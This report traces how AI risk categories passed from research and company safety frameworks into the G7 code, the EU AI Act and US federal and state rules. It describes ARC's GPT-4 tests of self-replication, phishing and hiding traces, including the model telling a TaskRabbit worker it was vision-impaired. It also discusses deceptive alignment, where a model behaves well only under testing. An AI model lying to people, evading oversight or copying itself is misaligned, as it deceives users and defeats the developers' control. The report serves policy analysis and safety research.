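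OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to GPT-4 to look for this behaviour. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether such a program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity.

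In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, for help with a test that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason aloud, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and it told the worker it had a vision impairment. Shevlane and colleagues say that ARC used the model to generate the messages. The exchange is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 would lie to complete a task, but weak evidence that it could have run such a scheme alone.

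ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. However, it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not have the version that OpenAI finally released. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the final version. ARC's evaluations team also ran the replication test on Claude before Anthropic released it widely, so both developers were relying on the same outside group's test when they reported concern about self-replication in 2023.

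The word "deception" changed its meaning. Brundage and colleagues used it for people fooling other people with AI, but the literature on control is more concerned with a model that fools its own developer. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model might recognise a test and behave well only while being tested. They cited a 2022 paper for this possibility, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

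The early record on automated AI research is much thinner. The system card's "Acceleration" section is mainly about competition between developers. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how launching GPT-4 might speed up that competition, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would slow it. The card mentions AI systems that build better AI systems only in a remark in its section on jobs. Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues listed AI development as one of their main dangerous capabilities. The American memorandum of October 2024 is the first of the government texts compared earlier to name this domain separately. The researchers clearly came first here, although some of them were company employees.

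### The nine capabilities of May 2023

Shevlane and colleagues brought the two traditions together in one list. Its nine "non-exhaustive" entries include a version of every domain that recurs in later frameworks and government lists.

| Capability | What the model could do | Closest later domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit software flaws, avoid detection, plant bugs in code | Cyberattack |
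| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep track of what to hide | Loss of control |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change beliefs, or get people to do things they otherwise would not | Harmful manipulation |
| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain and use political influence | None of its own |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to weapons or help to build new ones | CBRN |
| Long-horizon planning | Make and adapt plans with many steps | None of its own |
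| AI development | Build new AI systems or speed up people who do | Automated AI research |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and whether it is in training, testing or use | Loss of control |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its environment, earn money and run further AI systems | Loss of control |

Some entries are general skills that could contribute to several kinds of harm, and most of these no longer appear as headings. Three of the others (weapons, cyberattack and AI development) became the dangers company frameworks cover most often.

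The paper also suggested tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as one way of defining an extreme risk. OpenAI's later framework has the same dollar figure but requires only thousands of casualties. Two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, so the company may have borrowed the figure, but it could also have chosen such a round number independently. Shevlane and colleagues left out harms that depend mainly on wider social forces, and harms from models that are bad at important tasks, because they thought this kind of testing was less useful for them, and company frameworks have similar gaps.

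Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked for AI developers: ten for Google DeepMind, two for OpenAI and one for Anthropic. Two more worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and one at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The other five were at ARC and the universities of Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge and Montréal, and two of them also belonged to other research institutes, Mila and the Collective Intelligence Project. None listed a government employer.

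They wrote for both companies and governments, asking developers to put these tests into their internal policies and policymakers to require outside audits and build the tests into regulation. The draft EU AI Act of the time concentrated on risky uses of AI, but they argued that a model with dangerous abilities could cause harm even in an apparently safe use.

Google's *Gemini* (2023) report, published in December, cites the paper as the basis for tests of dangerous capabilities, including persuasion and self-proliferation. But where the paper has "weapons acquisition", the report has "CBRN", the governments' term. A pledge by leading developers, which the White House announced in July, between the two documents, may explain the change.

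### How METR proposed the framework

ARC Evals, the ARC evaluations team behind the replication test, also proposed the safety framework. On 26 September 2023, it published its description of a "responsible scaling policy", an early name for a frontier safety framework. It credited much of the design to Paul Christiano of ARC, who had also co-written the May paper. The team later left ARC and became METR.

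METR did not give developers a fixed list of domains. It asked each one to set out:

- **Limits:** which test results would show that continuing was unsafe.
- **Protections:** which safeguards it needed to contain the risks.
- **Evaluation:** how it would catch early warning signs.
- **Response:** whether it was prepared to pause if the safeguards fell short.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders could check that it kept its promises.

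However, the proposal does include two worked examples, one of them about bioweapons. If a model could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory work, the developer would have to stop every user, including its own staff, from getting such help, and protect the model from theft. If the developer could not control what users did, it would have to keep the model out of use. If it could not secure the model, it would also have to stop building more models of that kind until it could.

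The other example is a model that replicates autonomously, spreading like a computer worm, possibly in millions of copies, until it is impractical to shut down. The proposal mentions cyberattacks only as something such a model might do, and automated AI research as an extreme case that might justify an indefinite pause. The two examples thus combined an old government category with a new research concern.

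Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September, but it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and helping with the tests of autonomy. Anthropic's own addition was a set of AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms.

Officials took up the idea within weeks. ARC Evals' page, as revised in October, links to a speech on responsible scaling by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and to a press release on the same subject from a California state senator. By then Britain's government was urging developers to adopt such policies, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed this. ARC Evals had also communicated with officials more directly, by answering a US government agency's request for comments on AI accountability.

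METR said that it had designed the policies for developers, not policymakers, and that they were no substitute for regulation. It strengthened that passage in October after readers worried that it had implied otherwise. METR hoped that companies' experience would give regulators practices to start from and people to hire. But it warned that regulation should not simply copy the companies, so the framework's inventors saw the risk that governments would take their rules from developers.

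### How far a common source explains the agreement

A common source explains well why the frameworks and the government lists share the weapons and cyber domains. Treaties, NATO and national commissions had settled on these categories before anyone applied them to language models, and OpenAI's footnote proves one case of borrowing. The older texts reflected long-standing agreement that the weapons are terrible, but they did not cover how much a chatbot would help an attacker. Agreement that AI makes the weapons easier to build depended on newer tests, which in early 2023 had found real but limited help.

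The sources for the loss of control and automated AI research domains are much harder to separate from the companies. Company employees wrote much of the key paper, and ARC tested the companies' models. An official who took these domains from the research literature was also taking them partly from developers' staff, so a shared origin and copying from companies are not competing explanations here.

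Five people worked on both the 2018 report and the 2023 paper. Four of them were at Oxford or Cambridge in 2018, and two of those four had joined Google DeepMind by 2023. Those two, at least, were concerned about dangerous AI before they joined the company, which makes it less likely that developers invented these dangers to suit themselves. But the companies and the researchers did not judge the dangers independently of each other, because by 2023 they were partly the same people.

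A narrow group of experts can also miss risks. OpenAI admitted that its choice of experts for GPT-4 probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Most of those experts also had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company had examined twelve areas of risk, including privacy, bias and economic disruption, but its framework covered only a few of them.

The documents do not show who first put the control domains on a list of things to test. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in two events in February 2023, one of them a workshop on dangerous capabilities that Jade Leung of OpenAI helped to organise. OpenAI published the system card the next month and the paper followed in May, so the ideas may have passed between the two groups in either direction before either wrote them down. The commission's silence about loss of control is also weak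 evidence of what governments were considering. NSCAI described its 15 members as technologists, security professionals, business executives and academics, and its public report shows what that group chose to emphasise. Officials may have studied other dangers in secret.

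## How the wording of a 2023 company pledge reached the G7 code and EU law

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, which set them out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In the first, the companies agreed to red-team their new models with "significant attention" to five risks.

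Much of that list reappeared in October 2023 in a code of conduct that the G7 governments wrote for AI developers, and then in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Long phrases match across the three texts, so there is little doubt that wording was copied, but it is much less clear who wrote it first.

### The five risks in the pledge

The entry on weapons covers biological, chemical and radiological risks, mainly from systems that "lower barriers to entry" for people who want to develop, design, acquire or use such weapons. The entry on cyber capabilities covers systems that help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", which means finding a flaw in software, turning it into a working attack and carrying the attack out. It notes that the same abilities could be useful for defence. The remaining entries cover a model's interaction with other systems and tools,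 including "the capacity to control physical systems"; its capacity to copy itself; and risks to society, such as bias and discrimination.

OpenAI had looked at all of these before it released GPT-4 that March, but the pledge does not simply copy OpenAI's list. It leaves out nuclear weapons, which OpenAI's testing had covered, without explanation. One possible reason is that companies cannot fully test for nuclear risk without classified information.

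The promises applied only to models more powerful overall than those already available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep them only until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" took effect, so they expected governments to legislate on the subjects in the pledge. The White House announced in the same document that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) pointed out that the commitments fell well short of several bills then before Congress and could become an excuse for delaying those bills.

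### The same passage in three texts

The G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, trace the code to the group's summit that May, where leaders agreed to work together on policy for generative AI. The EU takes part in the G7 alongside the seven member countries. The code contains eleven actions for developers, and the first includes seven risks to consider when testing.

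At that point the EU's lawmakers had not agreed on how the AI Act should treat general-purpose models. In *Lineage Entries*, a collection on legal definitions of AI, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe negotiations that went on until the last minute. Recital 110 of the finished Act is a long explanatory paragraph on the dangers of these models. Recitals impose no duties, but they help courts and regulators interpret the articles that do. This one matters because it lists four kinds of weapons, none of which appear in the Act's binding definition of systemic risk.

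The table compares the lists of risks in the pledge, the code and the text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page.

| Risk | Pledge, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Recital 110, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological; "lower barriers to entry" | Adds nuclear weapons and "non-state actors" | Keeps nuclear weapons, drops non-state actors |
| Cyber | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", with a note on defensive uses | Same phrase and same note | Same phrase, no note on defence |
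| Tool use | "the capacity to control physical systems" | Adds interference with critical infrastructure | Same as the code |
| Copying | Models that "make copies of themselves" | Adds "training other models" | Same as the code |
| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | Adds breaches of the law, including on privacy | Keeps bias, drops breaches of the law |
| Democracy and rights | Not listed | Disinformation and harm to privacy | Same as the code |
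| Chain reactions | Not listed | One event that affects "up to an entire city" | Same as the code |
| Misuse and control in general | Not listed | Not listed | Misuse, and failures of "alignment with human intent" |

The wording that introduces the risks also carried over, but it grew weaker as the list grew longer. The companies promised "significant attention" to the risks, organisations following the code should "devote attention" to them "as appropriate", and the recital mentions a need to "pay attention" to them. The AI Act does, however, place binding duties on developers in its articles.

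A missing comma helps show the route. The pledge lists "design" and "acquisition" as separate things an attacker might do. The G7 code and Recital 110 both have "design acquisition", which makes no sense. The Japanese government's copy of the code, in the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, has the same error, so it isn't a fault in a single web page. Scholars of old manuscripts use shared mistakes like this to work out which copy a scribe used. Two people could drop the same comma by accident, but the recital also repeats the code's 31-word entry on chain reactions exactly, including the odd phrase "an entire domain activity". The EU's drafters must have worked from the G7 code or a draft of it, not directly from the pledge.

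The pledge influenced more than the code's list of risks. Each of the companies' eight commitments, from sharing information to using AI against climate change, has a counterpart among the code's eleven actions. Even minor provisions carried over. Both texts suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses, and both describe protection against insider threats as "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The three actions without a commitment of their own in the pledge concern risk management policies, technical standards, and the handling of data and intellectual property.

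### What each step added and dropped

The G7 restored the older CBRN grouping by adding nuclear weapons. The code's reference to non-state actors directed attention to terrorists and other private groups, though its wording does not exclude states. Neither change depended on new evidence about what chatbots could do. Officials appear to have used the categories they already had.

"Training other models" is a more surprising addition. It brought a form of automated AI research into an intergovernmental text a year before the American memorandum of October 2024 made it a separate subject for testing. The G7 put it in the same entry as self-replication, and the EU's later Code of Practice also groups the two, under loss of control. The Code may have followed the G7 in this, but Shevlane and colleagues had listed both in May 2023, so its drafters could have found the idea elsewhere.

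The code also added risks beyond those in companies' safety frameworks. Its entries on disinformation, democratic values and breaches of the law reflect concerns the G7 governments had long expressed in their statements about AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found that the code closely matched policies its members already had. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, focused more on the entries on self-replication and weapons, which it read as leaders' tacit endorsement of a controversial view that AI might threaten human existence. Both readings have some support, since the code gives all seven risks the same weight.

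The EU's lawmakers shortened the wording they borrowed, leaving out the point that cyber capabilities can help defenders. This changes the meaning of the entry, because the pledge and the code both accept that a developer might reasonably build such capabilities into a product. The lawmakers may have disagreed with that view or may only have wanted a shorter paragraph.

Lawmakers attributed the recital's list to "international approaches", and it draws on two. Its first item, on misuse and alignment with human intent, repeats wording from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed in early November 2023. The rest closely follows the Hiroshima code. Lawmakers therefore probably put the passage together after both texts were public, near the end of the negotiations. Before the borrowed list, they also added a broader one of their own that covers major accidents, disruption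 of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

The EU had itself helped to agree both of these international documents. The entry on chain reactions resembles the idea of systemic risk that the EU was then writing into the Act. European officials may have proposed the entry to the G7 and then quoted it as coming from an international source. The public texts alone don't show whether this happened.

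### Two lists in the American order

The White House issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on the same day as the G7 code. The order contains two lists of dangerous capabilities, which appear to come from different sources.

The better-known list is in the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the type of model that its reporting rules covered. The definition gives three examples of serious risk: CBRN weapons, cyber operations and evasion of human control. Governments had long used "dual-use" for technology with both civilian and military applications. The definition applied to a model even if the developer had added safeguards, since users might be able to remove them.

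The order's definition closely resembles a research paper from the same summer, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper gives four examples of dangerous capabilities, and the order includes all but persuasive, personalised disinformation. The paper describes a model "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order's last example is the evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The paper's weapons example concerns a non-expert who can "design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons. The order combines those terms with the pledge's verbs "acquire" and "use" and its idea of lower barriers.

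The close resemblance suggests borrowing, but its direction is uncertain. Anderljung and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2023 and revised it on 7 November, eight days after the order, so a phrase in the revised version could echo the order. More likely, the order's drafters knew the July version, which was written to influence regulation. Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm, and most of the others worked at universities and think tanks. If the drafters did borrow from the paper, they took wording from a group that included company staff, though the paper does not record who suggested which phrase.

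The paper also warned that its definition was not precise enough for regulation. The order addressed this by adding measurable limits. Until officials set better ones, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the models were trained mainly on biological sequence data. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of notes from the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre called the three risks "somewhat speculative", although he saw early signs of them in existing models. According to Scharre, officials chose the larger limit to cover future models but not existing ones. The definition therefore relied on forecasts, as the companies' first frameworks did.

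The order's other list, in its section on reporting, covers four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence "real or virtual events", and self-replication. These match the pledge's first four risks, in the same sequence. Until official guidance on testing was issued, companies had to give the government the results of any red-teaming they had done on these subjects. This duty made only part of the voluntary promise binding, because it did not require companies to run new tests. Scharre also noted that the order had no provision for cases where the government found a company's precautions inadequate.

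This reporting list and the G7 code were published on the same day, and both add a mention of "non-state actors" to the list in the July pledge. American officials may have worked on both texts, or the same discussions may have shaped them.

Bias, the pledge's fifth risk, is on neither list. The omission is weak evidence of how seriously the administration took bias, since other parts of the order deal at length with discrimination, privacy, consumers and workers. Lenhart and colleagues explain that the definition was meant to identify which models the government needed to monitor for national security. Civil rights and labour groups still objected that the order's most concrete category of model left everyday harms to weaker rules. Companies were more comfortable with the category because they were already doing much of the testing.

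The order's two lists left out bias, which made them closer to the companies' frameworks than the pledge had been. The order cannot have been the original source of that choice, because Anthropic's framework of September 2023 had already concentrated on catastrophic risks, and the research paper had not included bias among its examples of dangerous capabilities.

Parts of the 2023 executive order outlasted its revocation in January 2025. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, had used the three examples unchanged in a report on models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Lenhart and colleagues found the same security-focused definition in later Commerce proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in a 2026 executive order resemble those in the 2023 order.

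### Who wrote the July pledge

The White House did not name a drafter in either of its main announcements about the pledge. In July, it presented the commitments as ones the companies were making. In September, when eight more companies signed, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, it said the administration had "secured" the commitments. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, an Associated Press report, O'Brien and Miller wrote that the Biden administration had "brokered" the safeguards, which could mean that officials wrote the terms or only persuaded the companies to accept them.

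Several groups had a chance to shape the pledge. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and the White House then held a meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices at the companies' request. Their request is the most direct evidence that the companies raised a risk on the list, but it does not show that they wrote the cyber entry. In June, Biden met researchers and other experts in San Francisco.

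The White House named 20 countries that it had consulted "in developing these commitments", including the other six G7 countries. The G7 had started its own work on AI two months before the pledge, so some phrases that seem to have passed from the pledge to the Hiroshima code could have first come from an ally. The list includes four EU members (France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) but not the EU itself.

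The published record does not show who wrote the pledge's list of risks. Company staff may have written it and officials accepted it, or officials may have written it and asked the companies to sign. The two sides may also have drafted it together, perhaps starting from the tests that OpenAI and others had already run. The companies signed the pledge and the White House published it, but neither fact shows who wrote it. Earlier drafts or accounts from the people who negotiated it could settle the question.

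The companies could, however, have refused to sign, so the pledge contains nothing that any of the seven found unacceptable, whoever drafted it. This gives them some influence over every later text that started from the same list, because the list already left out any risk they would have refused to accept.

### What the shared wording shows

The texts that came after the pledge did not need the companies' signatures, and governments added entries on disinformation, democratic values and breaches of the law to them. The companies might well have accepted these entries in July 2023 if someone had proposed them. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) quotes Anthropic's statement of November 2023 that the G7 code would inform its practices "alongside the White House Commitments". But endorsing a text is easier than promising to follow it, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments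 to the White House?* (2025) reports that companies have not formally signed the code in the way they signed some national pledges.

The later drafters added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure and models that train other models, which is also the best evidence that they thought about the list rather than just copying it. The American order went further on nuclear risk by telling the Energy Department to build tools for testing models. The department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and had expertise that the companies lacked.

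The risks that stayed on the list are weaker evidence of independent agreement. The G7 code and the recital each kept all five of the pledge's risks. If each group of drafters had reassessed the evidence from scratch, at least one would probably have questioned self-replication, which GPT-4 had failed at in testing that spring. But negotiators usually find it easier to add an item than to remove one that others have accepted, and a government that wanted to delete self-replication would have had to justify changing the existing text. The fact that self-replication stayed on the list therefore does not show that the EU's member states examined the risk and reached the same conclusion as the seven companies.

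For the same reason, the pledge, the code and the recital should count as one negotiated judgement on the five risks they share, not three independent ones. Companies and several governments helped to form that judgement, and later drafters chose to keep it. On nuclear weapons and the other additions, the governments' judgement is more clearly their own. The definition in the American order has a different origin, but it is not fully independent either, because the researchers and the companies' staff overlap.

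When Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks, two and five months after signing the pledge, they had already promised a government that they would test for weapons, cyber and self-replication. Google's use of "CBRN" in its Gemini report that December fits the official texts of October better than the July pledge, which leaves out nuclear weapons. But OpenAI had already used the four-part grouping in March.

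The cyber entry that OpenAI took from the EU's Code of Practice includes "vulnerability discovery" and "operational use", two phrases from the pledge that OpenAI had signed at the White House in July 2023.

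## Rules that rely on the companies' own frameworks

A government can rely on companies' judgement without copying their wording. It can require each developer to publish a safety framework and then hold the developer to it. The company still sets the thresholds and sometimes chooses which dangers to cover.

Officials first asked developers to publish their safety policies. They then collected the policies' common features as good practice, and later wrote rules that require such a policy or treat industry practice as a standard. At each step, companies nearly always decided how much danger was too much, even where governments named the dangers.

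### Britain's request in 2023

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Anthropic answered in a letter dated 5 October and published the same answers in *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. By 27 October, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published theirs, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023).

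The UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) as a guide to accompany the answers. In July, the month of the White House pledge, many leading companies had accepted six of its nine processes, including red teaming and the protection of model weights. The seventh was "responsible capability scaling", the British name for the kind of framework that ARC Evals had proposed and Anthropic had adopted in September. Officials suggested the other two, on monitoring misuse and controlling training data. Britain wrote the questions, but most of the headings came from practices that companies had already promised or begun.

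Officials described the guide as a snapshot of practices that some developers already followed and others that academics and civil society were considering. They said that the guide was not government policy and that developers "will be best placed to determine" the practices' applicability.

Under the advice on capability scaling, a developer should assess a model's risks before training it, set risk thresholds in advance, plan extra safeguards for each threshold and prepare to pause if those safeguards were not ready. The thresholds should be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Because tests are unreliable, developers should also set lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action early.

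The advice was much less specific about which risks to include. Risk assessments should try to cover all plausible and consequential risks, and the example of a threshold was a model that significantly increases the risk of "cyberattacks or fraud". Few companies' frameworks treat fraud as a risk domain, so the companies did not take their lists from this example. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, described capability scaling as a way for firms to set out ahead of time which risks they would monitor, so the firms chose the risks themselves.

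### Seoul and the promise to set thresholds

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea turned this optional advice into a pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East initially signed it. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it enough. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

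The commitments left each company to choose its own severe risks and thresholds instead of listing them. Companies were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Each company also had to explain how it had chosen its risks and thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and respect the international agreements its government had joined. A treaty on biological weapons might lead a company to include that risk, but the commitments did not require any government to approve the company's choices.

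In a separate ministerial statement the next day, representatives of 27 countries and the EU were more specific and named two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by replicating itself without permission. They planned to work with companies on thresholds for such risks, but the statement did not bind the companies.

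The timing of the frameworks suggests that the summit led some companies to publish them. Of the sixteen signatories, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one by the time they signed, and Google DeepMind's was a few days old. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, G42, Cohere and xAI published theirs around the time of the Paris summit, though xAI's was a draft. Some of them might have done so anyway, but it is hard to explain otherwise why so many published near the deadline. Governments took the idea of a framework from a non-profit and one developer, and then spread it to companies that had not adopted it.

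The pledge explains much less about why the frameworks cover the same dangers. Cohere met the same commitment with a framework that leaves out weapons. The other signatories could have made equally unusual choices, but most chose weapons and cyberattacks. They could draw on the earlier frameworks, the ministers' statement, the White House pledge and discussions in the Frontier Model Forum, and the Seoul text does not show which of these determined their choices.

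### Drafting the EU Code

The EU went further by naming the dangers itself. The AI Act required the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to encourage codes of practice explaining how to meet the Act's duties. The office could invite all providers of these models to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and other experts could "support the process". Lawmakers had therefore given the regulated companies a more direct role than outside groups before drafting began.

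Drafting of the Code started in September 2024, with close to a thousand participants. Independent experts chaired four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risks, how to reduce them technically, and how companies should govern themselves. The chairs wrote the drafts, and participants commented on each one in writing and in meetings. The chairs and their deputies also held separate workshops with the providers, which the Commission justified by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to providers.

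Three drafts appeared before the final text, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The list of risks that every signatory must assess became shorter during drafting.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed | Listed |
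| Manipulation | Listed, with disinformation | Listed as harmful manipulation | Listed as harmful manipulation |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Within loss of control | Within loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | For providers to consider | No longer a specified risk |

The change on discrimination was the most controversial. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the draft made optional something the law required, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The chairs could cite the same definition, which covers only risks specific to the most capable models. A small, old recruitment program can also discriminate, whereas a model plausibly has to be unusually capable to help with a biological weapon. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks,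 including risks to fundamental rights, but each developer decides whether to add discrimination to its own list.

Dropping discrimination brought the Code closer to the companies' frameworks, almost none of which include it. But the drafters kept manipulation, which most companies leave out, and stopped listing automated AI research separately, although six companies do. If automated AI research counts as its own domain, the overlap score used earlier, applied to the Code and OpenAI's April 2025 list, fell from 3/6 in the first draft to 2/5 in the final version, but if it counts as loss of control, the score rose from 3/5 to 3/4.

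Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that the process favoured large technology companies. The providers had workshops with the people writing the Code. Most other participants had to submit questions through an online tool during crowded meetings, where the questions with the most votes were most likely to get an answer. The groups argued that the companies' greater access had helped them weaken the text.

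The Commission justified the workshops by saying that providers would have to apply the Code. That is a good reason to consult providers about which tests are practical, but a weaker reason to give them extra time on which dangers belong on the list, because the people a model might harm have at least as much at stake. The chairs pointed out that civil society and independent experts also commented, which shows that these groups weren't excluded but not that they had equal access. Neither side's account proves that a provider secured a particular change to the list. A record of who proposed moving discrimination, and when, would be much better evidence.

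OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Although the Code fixes the list of risks, it relies heavily on each signatory's own document. A provider must write a "Safety and Security Framework" and define measurable risk tiers for each of the four domains, based mainly on what its models can do. At least one tier must be above any the current model has reached. The provider then uses its own criteria to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can question those criteria, but the Code does not give it a common threshold to apply to every company.

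### What the state legislatures decided

American states followed a similar division of labour. California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such ban, but it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and all covered developers to report serious incidents.

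New York made the same change within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of the text with California's approach. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Question | California SB 53 | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as amended |
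|---|---|---|---|
| How large a harm counts? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | As in California |
| Which routes to harm count? | CBRN help; serious crime or cyberattack by an AI acting alone; evading control | CBRN; serious crime by an AI acting alone | As in California |
| Who sets capability thresholds? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
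| Who chooses tests and safeguards? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who decides on release? | Developer | Developer, subject to a legal ban on unreasonable risk | Developer |
| How soon must a developer report an incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What is the largest penalty? | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

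The legislatures therefore defined what counts as a catastrophe but left developers to decide how close a model may come to causing one. California requires a framework to describe how the company sets and assesses the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows several tiers of thresholds but prescribes none. The company must also describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the Frontier Model Forum's members agree on a practice, the law gives every large developer a reason to address it.

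The legislature's own list differs from the companies' lists. It omits automated AI research, which six frameworks included, and adds crimes committed by an AI acting alone. It is also narrower on cyberattacks than the vetoed bill, SB 1047. It covers only attacks by an AI acting alone, while SB 1047 also covered a model that gave people precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

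Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, lawyers may prefer frameworks that contain less, and the law sets only a low minimum for how specific a threshold must be.

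Developers' positions on the bills varied with how much each bill left to the state to decide. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic at first asked for changes, then concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, supported it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed. OpenAI had written to Newsom the month before, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Trade groups for large technology companies opposed SB 53. After it passed, Meta described it as a step towards balanced regulation.

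OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for New York's law when Hochul signed it, while calling for federal legislation. But Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against the law's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his bid for Congress.

Anthropic gave the clearest acknowledgment of how this route works when it argued for SB 53 partly because the law matched existing practice. The law is still useful because it binds developers that would otherwise promise less and protects employees who report dangers, a protection that a company cannot credibly guarantee by itself. But turning existing practice into law doesn't test whether the practice is good enough.

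At the federal level, a similar proposal came from a company. OpenAI hosts a blueprint for a federal framework on its website, and its main requirements are evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders can compare, third-party audits and a condition on government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the blueprint presents these requirements as a list of obligations when they are a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. For instance, an audit of severe-risk tests can only be as good as the agreed method for running them, and companies know more about those methods than anyone else.

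### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the latest American version of the voluntary pledge. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out four layers of control and audit:

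- **Internal controls:** the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- **An internal team:** staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator:** an independent organisation assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
- **A board committee:** independent directors receive reports from the internal and external teams and oversee the repairs.

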